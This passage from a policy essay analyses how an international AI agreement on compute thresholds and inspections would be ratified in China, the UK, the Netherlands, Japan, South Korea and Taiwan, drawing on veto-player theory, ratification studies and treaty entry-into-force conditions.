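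Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, offers a less forgiving explanation. He calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of a binding treaty but has so far served mainly to express support for an idea. A government gets credit for supporting human rights as soon as it signs, but if it ratifies, it must also report on its compliance and face questions from the other parties. Signatories already have a duty not to defeat the convention's purpose, but the convention's obligations are so general that few governments would have to change anything to fulfil that duty.

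The treaty record cannot show which explanation matters more. Norway, at least, cannot have been undecided about how to treat companies, since it chose at signature to apply the convention's main duties to them. It has had more than two years to ratify. The incentives support Jimoh's view. The convention sets no deadline for ratification, and a state that stays out loses no trade or access to technology. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, states that stayed out faced trade restrictions. An AI agreement could create similar pressure by reserving some benefit, such as easier access to advanced chips, for states that ratify.

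## Approval in China, the United Kingdom and the chip-producing states

An AI agreement would achieve little without China, whose companies train most of the leading non-American models. If it tracked or limited chips, it would also need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which produce most of the world's advanced chips or the machines and materials needed to make them. The United Kingdom makes few chips, but its AI Security Institute would be an obvious choice to carry out evaluations. The legislatures of China and Britain rarely reject a treaty. A treaty is more likely to wait for years because the government does not press for approval.

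### The legal steps in China

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), has nearly 3,000 members and normally meets once a year. Its Standing Committee, with about 170 members, usually meets every two months and decides on important treaties. The State Council, led by the premier, is the government. The NPC Standing Committee's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) divides treaty work between the Standing Committee and the State Council.

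A ministry first drafts China's proposed text and sends it to the State Council, which decides whether to negotiate and sign. If the talks lead to major changes, the State Council must examine the draft again. Chinese negotiators would therefore have to ask Beijing before agreeing to cut a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, even on the last night of a conference.

After signature, the State Council checks the text and sends the most important agreements to the Standing Committee. These include political, border and judicial assistance treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and any agreement whose parties have decided that it needs ratification. In October 2025, the committee approved judicial assistance treaties with Zimbabwe and Ethiopia, according to Global Times (2025). The president then ratifies the agreements that the committee has approved. The State Council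 can approve other agreements itself, and ministries can conclude minor ones in their own fields.

A treaty capping training runs would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee, but a technical agreement between two ministries to exchange incident reports might not. The treaty's wording can also change who decides, because the 1990 law leaves the decision to the State Council if a treaty among several states provides for "acceptance" instead of ratification. It is unclear whether this rule would still apply if the treaty conflicted with Chinese law.

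The 1990 law appears to be unchanged. China Justice Observer reported that the State Council issued more detailed rules for ministries in 2022, but these concern the government's part of the process. A revision of the law is not listed in the Standing Committee's five-year legislative plan, which NPC Observer translated in 2023, or in its plan for 2026, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026). However, the committee can add items to its plans. On 6 November 2026 it amended fifteen laws in one decision, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) named only the Emergency Response Law, so the 1990 law could be among the other fourteen.

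### Why the Standing Committee's vote matters less

The Communist Party's leaders have usually decided the outcome before the Standing Committee votes. A 2023 law on foreign relations puts a central party body in charge of foreign policy decisions. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan also requires it to refer major legislative questions to the party's Central Committee. That rule concerns legislation, but the party is unlikely to give the Standing Committee more freedom over treaties.

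The same people also take part in several stages of approval. Xi Jinping leads the party and, as president, ratifies treaties. The premier and the Standing Committee's chairman both sit with him on the party's seven-member top committee. The Standing Committee sometimes resists the government on ordinary laws. In April 1999, a bill to replace road tolls with a fuel tax fell one vote short, although the committee passed it six months later. There seems to be no public record of the Standing Committee defeating a treaty.

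The main debate over an AI agreement would probably take place among China's ministries, security agencies and armed forces before China signed. The industry ministry might want the access to foreign chips that an agreement could bring, while the military might refuse to let inspectors near its data centres. A Chinese signature should therefore be a fairly strong sign that the main domestic opponents have given way. American negotiators can estimate how many senators support a treaty, but they would have little way of knowing whether the Chinese military had objected to it.

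China might also find it easier than the United States to impose an agreement on companies, because its ministries can issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature. A general AI law seems further off, since the 2026 plan lists AI only among subjects for officials to research and draft, with no date for a vote.

### China's fast and slow ratifications

China can approve an agreement quickly when it wants one. On 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The Standing Committee approved it less than four months later, on 6 November, according to its published decision. China was the first of 38 founding members to approve it (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

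The committee can act even faster. China signed a convention creating an international mediation organisation on 30 May 2025, and the convention was on the agenda for a session that began on 24 June (NPC Observer, 2025). But China had promoted both the mediation organisation and the AI organisation. The AI organisation's work includes sharing technology and coordinating national strategies, so joining it is a much smaller concession for China than accepting a limit on training would be.

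China's record on treaties that restrict it is more mixed. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature. The government sent the treaty to the legislature in 2000, but China has still not ratified it. China maintains that it has not tested a nuclear weapon since July 1996, so the ban would not require it to change its declared policy. The most likely explanation is that China does not want to be bound while the United States is not.

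China also signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of speech and the right to a fair trial, in October 1998 but has never ratified it. Chinese officials have said that they must first adapt domestic law, a reason that a government can use to delay ratification indefinitely.

China can approve a treaty domestically and wait to ratify it, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Standing Committee approved the Convention on 30 December 1996, but China did not deposit its instrument of ratification until 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. China could likewise approve an AI agreement and wait for the US Senate to vote before ratifying it. This would protect China from being bound without the United States, but it would also make the whole agreement depend on the US decision.

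China signed its Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections with the IAEA on 31 December 1998 and brought it into force in March 2002, while the United States did not bring its own into force until 2009. China's protocol is much narrower, however, so its faster approval does not show that Beijing would quickly accept inspectors in its AI data centres.

### The United Kingdom

The British government can ratify most treaties without winning a vote. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister must put the treaty before Parliament with an explanation, then wait 21 days on which both the House of Commons and the House of Lords sit. This takes about five weeks during term and longer over a holiday. If neither house votes against the treaty in that time, the government may ratify it.

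If only the Lords object, the minister can still ratify the treaty after explaining why it should go ahead. If the Commons object, the minister must give an explanation and wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can object again. The Commons can keep objecting without limit, so in theory they can block a treaty indefinitely.

The Commons has never used its power to delay a treaty, as Goldsmith (2025) points out in *Treaty scrutiny*. Lord Goldsmith, a former attorney general, was chair of the Lords committee that examines treaties at the time. He told the Lords in March 2026 that governments tend to refuse the Commons time to debate treaties, and without a debate it cannot vote to delay them (Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026)). The Lords have voted against only one treaty, the 2023 agreement to send asylum seekers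 to Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months after the vote.

Ministers have other ways to limit scrutiny. In exceptional cases they can skip the waiting period, provided that neither house has already voted against the treaty. They can also refuse to extend it, as they did for the agreement transferring the Chagos Islands to Mauritius, which left Goldsmith's committee just over three weeks to report. Trade agreements get more time by informal arrangement, usually three to four months. An AI agreement would not automatically qualify for the extra time, even if it affected British companies as much as a trade agreement would.

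The Act's definition of a treaty includes amendments but not decisions that an international body makes under a treaty. Parliament would therefore have another 21 sitting days to object if the parties amended a compute threshold in the treaty's text, but not if a technical body changed the threshold using powers in the original treaty.

Implementing legislation is usually a greater obstacle. Treaties do not change British law by themselves, so Parliament normally passes any necessary act before the government ratifies. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, Parliament passed the act in April 1996 and the government ratified in May. The United States ratified the convention before passing its legislation. A treaty that gave evaluators compulsory access to models would also need a British act, because developers currently give the AI Security Institute access voluntarily.

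MPs can vote against such a bill or try to amend it. Goldsmith argues that this is a poor substitute for examining the treaty, because the government has already fixed its policy by then and many treaties need little or no legislation. His objection is strongest for an agreement that mainly restricts the state, such as a limit on military training runs, because it might need no bill.

Parliament can also demand more control when a treaty is important enough. In 2018 it passed a law that made the agreement on leaving the EU subject to approval by the Commons. The Commons rejected that agreement by 432 votes to 202 in January 2019 and twice more by the end of March. A government without a secure majority could face a similar demand over an AI treaty, but Parliament made the Brexit requirement as an exception for one agreement.

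No rule requires a minister to start the process by a certain date, so the government could leave the Council of Europe's AI convention unratified for more than two years after signing it.

### The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Japan supplies other equipment and many of the chemicals, while South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. An agreement like the MIRI draft would depend on all three countries.

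Chip-producing states have already cooperated on chips without a treaty. In January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding with the United States on restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The governments never published a text. Each changed its own export rules later that year, and no legislature had to approve an agreement. This method is fast, but a government can drop its controls just as quickly, and China is very unlikely to accept it as a model for limits that apply to every country.

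A broader group signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) lists Japan, South Korea, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom among the ten signatories. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign. The signatories plan to carry out the declaration through working groups, which suggests it is non-binding.

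The Dutch parliament can approve a binding agreement without a vote. If the government submits a treaty for tacit approval, the treaty is approved after thirty days unless either house, or one-fifth of the members of either house, asks for an explicit decision. Thirty of the 150 members of the lower house can therefore force the government to seek approval through an act of parliament. The act needs an ordinary majority in each house, or two-thirds of the votes cast if the treaty conflicts with the constitution.

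Some Dutch treaties need no parliamentary approval, including those that last no more than a year and impose no major costs. An agreement to share chip export data for a one-year trial might qualify. The Dutch parliament would also have no separate vote on an agreement that the EU concluded alone.

Japan's constitution requires the Diet, its parliament, to approve treaties, but the cabinet concludes many agreements alone. In 1974 Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira told the Diet which agreements it must approve, and governments still follow his list. The list covers agreements that require new laws or prevent the repeal of existing ones, agreements that require spending beyond the budget, and politically important agreements that need ratification.

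A treaty that obliged developers to report training runs would probably meet the first condition. Japan's AI law of 2025 encourages companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties, so the Diet might have to pass a stronger law. An agreement to share information that officials already collect might not need a vote in the Diet.

Japan's lower house can approve a treaty alone if the upper house rejects it and a joint committee fails to settle the difference, or if the upper house does not act within thirty days. This happened in 1960 with the revised security treaty between Japan and the United States. The lower house approved it on 20 May, after police had removed opposition members who were blocking the speaker. The upper house never voted, and the approval took effect on 19 June despite mass protests. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi announced his resignation four days later.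 Timing is a more common problem, because governments usually submit treaties in the session from January to June, and a treaty that misses it may wait until the next year.

South Korea's president ratifies treaties, but Article 60 of the constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for several kinds, including those that concern mutual security, restrict sovereignty, impose a heavy financial burden or deal with matters that require legislation. A compute cap would probably fall into at least one of these groups. The Assembly consents by a majority of the members present, if more than half of its members attend.

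Winning a simple majority can still take years. South Korea and the United States signed a trade agreement in June 2007, renegotiated parts of it in 2010 and completed domestic approval only in 2011. South Korea's National Assembly approved it by 151 votes to 7 that November, in a session that the governing party had called without warning and in which an opposition member set off tear gas.

In November 2025, the South Korean government avoided an Article 60 vote on $350 billion of investment in the United States by signing a memorandum with Washington that it treated as non-binding. Opposition politicians argued that the cost required the Assembly's consent. The investments still needed a law, and in January 2026 President Trump threatened higher tariffs because the Assembly had not passed it. A non-binding AI agreement could also depend on new legislation if it called for companies to do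 something that existing law did not require.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but cannot join most treaties. The UN Secretary-General, the depositary for many of them, follows the General Assembly on who counts as a state. In 1971 the Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative. When Taiwan tried to join the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2007, the Secretary-General refused its instrument. If China or the UN were the depositary for an AI agreement open only to states, Taiwan could not join.

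Negotiators in other fields have found ways to include Taiwan. The World Trade Organization admits customs territories that control their own foreign trade, whether or not they are states. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", three weeks after China. Some fisheries agreements use the term "fishing entity". Under the convention on tuna and similar fish in the western and central Pacific, a fishing entity that agrees in writing to follow the rules can take part in decisions. Taiwan participates under the name Chinese Taipei, alongside China.

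Nuclear inspections are the closest precedent for chip inspections. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA in 1971, but the agency still inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors into Taiwanese chip factories without making Taiwan a party. Taiwan might object to having to follow rules it had no vote on.

Taiwan can also copy a treaty into its own law. In 2009, its legislature passed an act giving the two main UN human rights covenants, one of which China has not ratified, the force of domestic law. It could do the same with an international rule on tracking chips. Other governments would then rely on a domestic law that Taiwan could repeal without breaching any treaty.

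The customs territory model seems the most promising for an AI agreement, because Taiwan's importance comes from the goods it exports. Negotiators would have to include this model from the start, since China could oppose a later amendment to admit Taiwan. Even then, Beijing would not want to strengthen Taiwan's international status, but an agreement without Taiwan's factories would leave many new chips uncounted.

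Taiwan's legislature might object too. It reviews important agreements, and opposition parties have held the majority since 2024. In 2014, students occupied the chamber for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement that Taiwan had signed with China the previous year. The legislature has never approved that agreement.

### Do authoritarian states ratify more easily?

Twelve days after China's Standing Committee approved the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the Russian news site Vesti.ru (2026) reported that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had accepted it by decree. The decree took effect on 26 November (Klerk.ru, 2026). By contrast, none of the ten states that signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 had ratified it by October 2026, according to Overheid.nl.

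However, the two agreements require different things, and Russia and China had political reasons to support an organisation based in Shanghai. The test ban is a better comparison because it set the same terms for all five recognised nuclear powers. Britain and France both ratified it on 6 April 1998. Russia followed in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. China and the United States have never ratified it, so the type of government does not explain the pattern well.

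Research on larger numbers of treaties also gives mixed results. Eric Neumayer's 2002 study *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?* found that democracies signed and ratified more environmental agreements. Oona Hathaway's 2007 article *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* found that democracies were less likely to join human rights treaties if their own records were poor, while a poor record made much less difference to undemocratic states. She argued that courts and voters can make a democracy keep its promises, so ratifying constrains it more than it would an undemocratic state.

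Authoritarian governments therefore seem able to ratify faster when their leaders want an agreement, but they do not seem more willing to accept one that restricts them. Hathaway's explanation would also apply to a compute cap. If Chinese courts and journalists could not expose a secret training run, the Chinese government would risk less by ratifying, and other governments would have to rely more on inspections.

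The table compares the six procedures for an agreement important enough to go to the legislature. The times are rough estimates based on legal deadlines and the cases above.

| Jurisdiction | Approver | Threshold | Usual time | Main veto point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Standing Committee, after the State Council | Majority of the committee's members | One to four months if China promoted the agreement; otherwise no limit | Party leadership, mostly before signature |
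| United Kingdom | Government, unless the Commons object | No vote needed | 21 sitting days, after any implementing act | Government's decision to proceed; the implementing bill |
| Netherlands | Both houses of parliament | Silence, or a majority in each house | 30 days if tacit; much longer by act | One-fifth of either house can force an act |
| Japan | Diet | Majority in each house, but the lower house prevails | One session, from January to June | Lower house |
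| South Korea | National Assembly | Majority of members present | No deadline; over four years for the American trade agreement | National Assembly |
| Taiwan | Legislature | Majority | No deadline | Other parties' refusal to admit Taiwan |

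## How several approvals combine into veto points

When several states have to approve the same text, each state's domestic politics limits what the others can get. An inspection clause weak enough for the Chinese military to accept might be too weak for the US Senate. A text can therefore fail even if every government negotiating it wants an agreement.

### Two tables and one text

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiations as a "two-level game". A negotiator bargains with foreign governments at one level and with domestic legislators, ministries and interest groups at the other. The agreed text must be identical at both levels, so a domestic amendment counts as a rejection unless the other parties accept it.

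A state's win-set contains the agreements that its domestic approvers would accept in a yes-or-no vote. An agreement is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap. Approvers compare the text with having no agreement, so people who would lose little if the talks failed are the hardest to satisfy. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have smaller win-sets for this reason. By the same logic, a country with leading AI developers would probably be harder to satisfy than one that buys its models abroad.

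Domestic approval also creates a risk that a government will break a promise it meant to keep because a body that must approve the agreement refuses. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection". In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing imports for customs, but Congress did not approve the change. In an AI agreement, a state that had handed over details of its training runs could not take them back if its partner's legislature then voted no. That state might also struggle to tell a real refusal from an excuse, because a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

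In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change policy. The more veto players there are, or the further apart their preferences, the fewer alternatives to existing policy will satisfy all of them. However, an additional veto player makes no difference if its preferences lie between those of the existing players. An upper house run by the same party as the lower house may add almost no difficulty, while a defence ministry with different aims can add a great deal. The number of chambers and votes is therefore only a rough guide to how hard approval will be.

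Current AI policy mostly lets developers train whatever models they like, so a deadlock among veto players favours developers. Once a treaty is in force, a similar deadlock could prevent its repeal, but it could also block overdue updates.

### A threshold that four states cannot share

Suppose states are negotiating a duty to report training runs above a compute threshold. A lower threshold covers more runs. State B's parliament will reject any threshold above 10^26 FLOP because it thinks too many dangerous models would escape reporting. State C's parliament wants to spare smaller companies the paperwork, so it will reject any threshold below 10^26 FLOP. State A would accept either position, and State D wants a lower threshold than C would ever accept.

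| State | Thresholds its approvers accept | Thresholds acceptable to all states so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP |
| B | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP |
| C | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP only |
| D | At most 10^25 FLOP | None |

A, B and C can agree only on 10^26. When D joins the talks, no number is acceptable to all four, although every state would accept some reporting duty. The negotiators could still conclude an agreement at 10^26 without D or at 10^25 without C, but leaving out C would defeat much of the purpose if it is home to the largest developers.

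A single threshold may suit A, B and C on the day of signing, but after a year's delay there may be none that all three accept. As algorithms improved, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a more capable model, and B's parliament might no longer accept a threshold that high. Cheaper chips would also let more small companies reach 10^26, so C's parliament might want a higher one.

### Ten approvals at 90 percent each

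If an agreement needs ten approvals and each has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. For a 90 percent chance overall, each approval would need a chance of about 99 percent. The United States and the EU alone could account for four of the ten: a Senate vote, an American implementing act, a decision by the EU's Council and a vote in the European Parliament.

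This calculation assumes that the approvals are independent, which they are not. A serious AI accident could make every legislature more willing to act, while a military crisis between the United States and China could make them all less willing. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of a good political climate, in which each approval has a 98 percent chance, and a 20 percent chance of a bad one, in which each has a 58 percent chance. Each approval still succeeds 90 percent of the time on average, but all ten now succeed about 65 percent of the time. If the approvals depended entirely on the same events, the figure would be 90 percent.

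Approvals can also be negatively correlated. News that Chinese developers had pulled ahead might make a cap on training more attractive to American senators and less attractive to Beijing. In the extreme case, exactly one of the ten approvers would refuse every time, so the agreement would never pass even though each approval would still have a 90 percent chance. Positive correlation seems more likely among allies, so 35 percent is probably too pessimistic for them. For an agreement between rivals, it is less clear whether 35 percent is too high or too low.

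The 90 percent figure also depends partly on the negotiators, who can choose a text that their legislatures are likely to accept. The calculation is more useful for judging how much an extra approval lowers a treaty's chances than for forecasting whether a particular treaty will pass.

### Studies of slow ratification

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson 2011, in print 2013) analysed 2,595 of these treaties that 176 states signed between 1959 and 2007. Both parties ratified within two years in only about half of cases, according to *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*, a summary of the research for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. About 600 treaties had still not entered into force at the end of 2007.

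Haftel and Thompson scored each state from 0, if its legislature had no vote on treaties, to 3, if approval required more than a simple majority in at least one chamber. They gave each treaty the higher of its two parties' scores, assuming that the slower state determines the timing. They then used a survival model, which estimates how likely a pending treaty is to enter into force at any given time. The model predicts that almost all treaties with a score of 0 will enter into force within five years, but only about half of those with a score of 2, which means approval requires a simple majority in each of two houses.

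Broader political constraints, such as courts and regional governments that can block policy, also slowed ratification, though the size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Haftel and Thompson plot predictions in which about 50 percent of treaties enter into force within five years when constraints are low and about 25 percent when they are high. But they also report that moving from average to high constraints lowers the rate of entry into force by only about eight percent. These figures are hard to reconcile, even though the model lets some effects change over time.

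Democracies ratified slightly faster once the model accounted for such obstacles. Haftel and Thompson suggest that governments in open political systems can more easily foresee which treaties will fail and avoid signing them. Pairs of states that voted alike at the United Nations also ratified faster. The most similar pairs needed about 20 months to reach a level of ratification that fairly dissimilar pairs reached in about 40. The United States and China would be among the dissimilar pairs.

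Investment treaties are in some respects easier to ratify than an AI treaty would be, because their texts resemble one another and few voters notice them. An AI treaty would be newer and more controversial, though a government that feared an AI disaster would have a stronger reason to hurry. Most investment treaties also need only two ratifications. If half of all pairs of states ratify within two years, and the two approvals are independent and equally likely, each state has about a 71 percent chance of ratifying in that time. The chance that ten such states would all do so is only about 3 percent. Positive correlation between their approvals would raise that figure, but all ten would still have to wait for the slowest state.

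Haftel and Thompson point out that a leader may sign a treaty among many states without intending to ratify it, expecting other states to take the blame when it fails. States may also withhold ratification together to bargain with those that ratified early, as some did over climate change.

Signatures can still help to win over domestic approvers. *Signaling by Signature* (Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward, 2016) models signing as a message to legislators who know little about an issue. If several well-informed states publicly sign, legislators elsewhere may conclude that the problem is important. Across 126 environmental agreements, the paper found that states were more likely to ratify when the signatories included countries with a lot of general or specialist knowledge. Well-informed countries are often also rich and influential, so some of the effect might come from pressure. For AI, a signature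 from a government that tests frontier models itself could persuade legislators more than several from governments that do not.

The evidence on veto players is mixed. Among 99 democracies between 1975 and 2010, the number of domestic veto players was not associated with how often a country concluded international agreements. Governments that face many veto players may pick easier agreements, in which case the effect would be weaker texts rather than fewer agreements.

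Even a weak agreement can fail to be ratified. In 2004, the governments of all 25 EU member states agreed on a reform of the EU's treaties that kept as many existing provisions as it changed, according to König and Finke (2007). French and Dutch voters still rejected it.

### When a difficult legislature is useful

A negotiator who faces a hostile legislature at home may get a better deal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often comes from being visibly unable to make concessions. In the threshold example, A and B alone could agree on any number from 10^25 to 10^26. If A's parliament refused anything below 5 × 10^25, B would have to accept a number between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 or go without an agreement. But if A's parliament insisted on at least 2 × 10^26, the two states could not agree on any number.

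American negotiators used this argument in the 1970s, when they told Panama that the Panama Canal treaty had to be acceptable to sixty-seven senators. This shows that negotiators believe in the tactic, but Putnam did not test how much they gain from it. He also notes that governments are often badly wrong about one another's domestic politics. A warning about the Senate may therefore sound like a bluff, or lead the other side to demand extra concessions to offset the risk that the treaty fails.

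An entrenched dictatorship can less plausibly claim than a democracy that domestic opposition limits what it can concede. In talks on a compute cap, the United States could cite the Senate as such a limit more convincingly than China could cite its legislature. China might reasonably respond by refusing to concede anything until the Senate had voted.

Difficult approval may also make a promise more believable. A government that has spent months winning over opponents has shown that it cares about the agreement, and has gained supporters who would object if it later broke its word. Haftel and Thompson cite research finding that investment treaties increase foreign investment once in force but have little or no effect when only signed. This fits the argument, but investors also gain legal rights when a treaty enters into force, so credibility may not be the whole explanation. For an AI agreement,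 the added credibility would have to outweigh the months or years in which no state was bound.

### Ways to win approval and what they cost

Reservations are the easiest way to bring in a reluctant state. State C could join an agreement with a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but with a reservation exempting its companies from reporting runs below 10^26. That would satisfy C's parliament and keep D in the agreement. But the other states would get no reports of C's runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and developers might move runs of that size to C. Approvers in A, B and D might also object that their own companies had to report more.

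A two-tier rule would avoid this inequality. All four states could require a short notice for runs above 10^25 and a full report for runs above 10^26. D would hear about the smaller runs, and C's smaller companies would only have to submit the short notice. This would work if C's parliament objects to the burden of reporting, but not if it objects to governments knowing about the smaller runs at all.

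Side payments win votes with benefits that may be unrelated to the agreement. The Carter administration offered public works projects, among other inducements, to senators undecided on the Panama Canal treaty. Putnam argues that the value of a side payment depends on how much it improves the odds of approval, not on its value to the country as a whole. A small benefit for an undecided senator can therefore be worth more than a large one for a senator who already supports the treaty. *The Ratification Premium* argues that even presidents with a reputation as doves can overcome domestic constraints by making deals with other elites, as President Obama did when he promised money for nuclear weapons facilities to win votes for New START.

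The drawback is that legislators learn to hold out for more. Some payments would also work against an AI agreement. Subsidies for chip factories might win votes for a cap on training, but they would increase the number of chips inspectors have to track.

Linking issues can create a majority where none existed. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised extra government spending and tax cuts worth 1 percent of national output, Japan pledged to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. Each policy already had powerful domestic supporters, but they could not win on their own. Putnam found that the foreign promises let these supporters prevail, and that the governments kept almost all their pledges.

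Under a similar package for AI, China might report on its training runs in exchange for easier access to American chips. Chip exporters would have a reason to lobby for the agreement. But the package would also attract opponents of chip exports who care little about reporting, and a dispute over either part could block both. The chips would also allow larger training runs in China, which would make accurate reports more important.

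Consulting legislators early saves money but takes time and reduces secrecy. When Congress introduced fast-track votes on trade agreements in 1974, after the dispute over the American Selling Price, it also created committees through which industries advised the negotiators. Companies sometimes made more realistic demands once they saw how their demands affected the talks. Negotiators can also consult groups in other countries. In 1977, the International Monetary Fund's negotiator met Italian unions and left-wing parties, then rewrote his proposal to emphasise long-term investment while keeping his short-term demands. The Italian Communists supported the proposal at first, but their support collapsed when the party split over it.

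Early consultation can also commit a government too soon. Suppose 45 percent of legislators would accept only a reporting treaty, another 45 percent would accept only an inspection treaty, and the remaining 10 percent prefer inspections but would accept either. Each treaty would then pass with 55 percent. If consultation led to an instruction to negotiate only for inspections, the government would lose a reporting treaty that its legislature would have approved and its partner might have preferred. Putnam uses numbers like these to argue that a divided country can be easier to reach agreement with than a united one. The argument depends on the voting rule, because neither treaty would pass if approval required two-thirds.

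### Where companies and security agencies have influence

Government agencies exert much of their influence before any vote. In the negotiations on the law of the sea, the US Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. If each agency writes the national position on its own subject, the combined position will probably be unacceptable to other countries. In AI talks, intelligence agencies would want to write the position on inspections, and their first draft might exclude every facility they use. A head of government would have to overrule them before the talks could get far.

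Developers have an early advantage because officials would have to ask them how many training runs a threshold would cover and what an inspection might reveal. A developer that overstated the burden of complying could get the threshold raised before any legislator had seen a draft.

A few companies would bear most of the costs of an AI agreement, while the benefits would be spread across the public. Putnam expects the groups most affected to have special influence at the approval stage in such cases. The US Senate quickly approved an investment treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 1992, but the Russian oil lobby opposed it in parliament. Nearly twenty years later, Haftel and Thompson reported that Russia had still not ratified it.

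AI companies might lobby on different sides. A developer that already trains very large models might accept a cap that stopped rivals from catching up, while those rivals opposed it. Developers might also support an agreement that bound their foreign competitors. Negotiators could look for such allies in other countries. In 1978, for example, Germans who supported higher spending welcomed American pressure for it.

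Security agencies can block an agreement without a formal vote. In 1930, Japanese leaders interpreted their constitution as giving the military a special role in approving a treaty that limited navies. Modern intelligence agencies have less direct power. Legislators rely on them to judge whether anyone could detect cheating, so an agency that doubted it could find hidden data centres might persuade enough senators to defeat a treaty. Outsiders would have difficulty checking that judgement, since most of the evidence would be secret.

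Companies keep some of their influence even after every legislature has voted. Putnam counts an agreement as rejected at home if the people needed to carry it out refuse to cooperate, as when unions resist an austerity programme their government has negotiated. Evaluators would need a developer's engineers to explain how a model works and which records matter. If the engineers answered slowly or incompletely, the evaluation could fail without the company openly breaking a rule.

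## Conditions for entry into force

The entry-into-force condition that negotiators write affects how likely an agreement is to take effect. If ten states each independently have a 90 percent chance of ratifying, all ten will ratify only about 35 percent of the time, but at least eight will ratify about 93 percent of the time. Negotiators also decide through this condition, sometimes unintentionally, which states can ask for something in return for ratifying.

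The condition for a treaty's entry into force can be a minimum number of ratifications, ratification by named states, ratification by states that account for a set share of the activity it regulates, or a combination of these.

| Treaty | Condition | Text adopted | Entry into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 3 September 1992 | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 8 months |
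| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three named states and any 40 others | 12 June 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 1 year 9 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | 10 September 1996 | Not in force | Over 30 years so far |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 11 parties with two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 1 year 4 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 11 December 1997 | 16 February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
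| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55 percent of world greenhouse gas emissions | 12 December 2015 | 4 November 2016 | 11 months |

These treaties differ too much for readers to rank the designs by the last column. For example, Kyoto set binding emission targets for industrialised countries, while Paris lets each government choose its own target.

### Any sixty-five states

Article XXI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced by the US State Department, says the Convention would enter into force 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. The two-year minimum gave governments time to prepare for inspections even if ratifications came quickly.

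Hungary deposited the sixty-fifth ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996, which meant the Convention would enter into force 180 days later. Another 22 states, including the United States and China, ratified in the meantime, so the Convention began with 87 parties. No single state could have stopped it by refusing to ratify. If American opponents had kept the United States out, the country would still have faced the Convention's restrictions on trade with non-parties.

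Requiring a set number of ratifications has the weakness of treating all states alike. Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons, ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention only in November 1997, six months after it took effect. A chemical weapons ban is still useful to its parties before such a state joins, because they have little reason to want the weapons themselves. If a treaty capping AI training used the same threshold of sixty-five ratifications, states with no large data centres could bring it into force, and it would restrain almost nobody. The Council of Europe's AI convention also requires a set number of ratifications, five, but its obligations are much lighter.

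### Named states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could not enter into force until its three depositaries, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, had ratified it. The American and Soviet governments deposited their ratifications on the same day, and the treaty took effect that day, so neither was bound before the other. The treaty did not require ratification by France and China, which already had nuclear weapons but did not join until 1992. If the negotiators had required all five nuclear powers to ratify, the treaty might have taken effect twenty-two years later.

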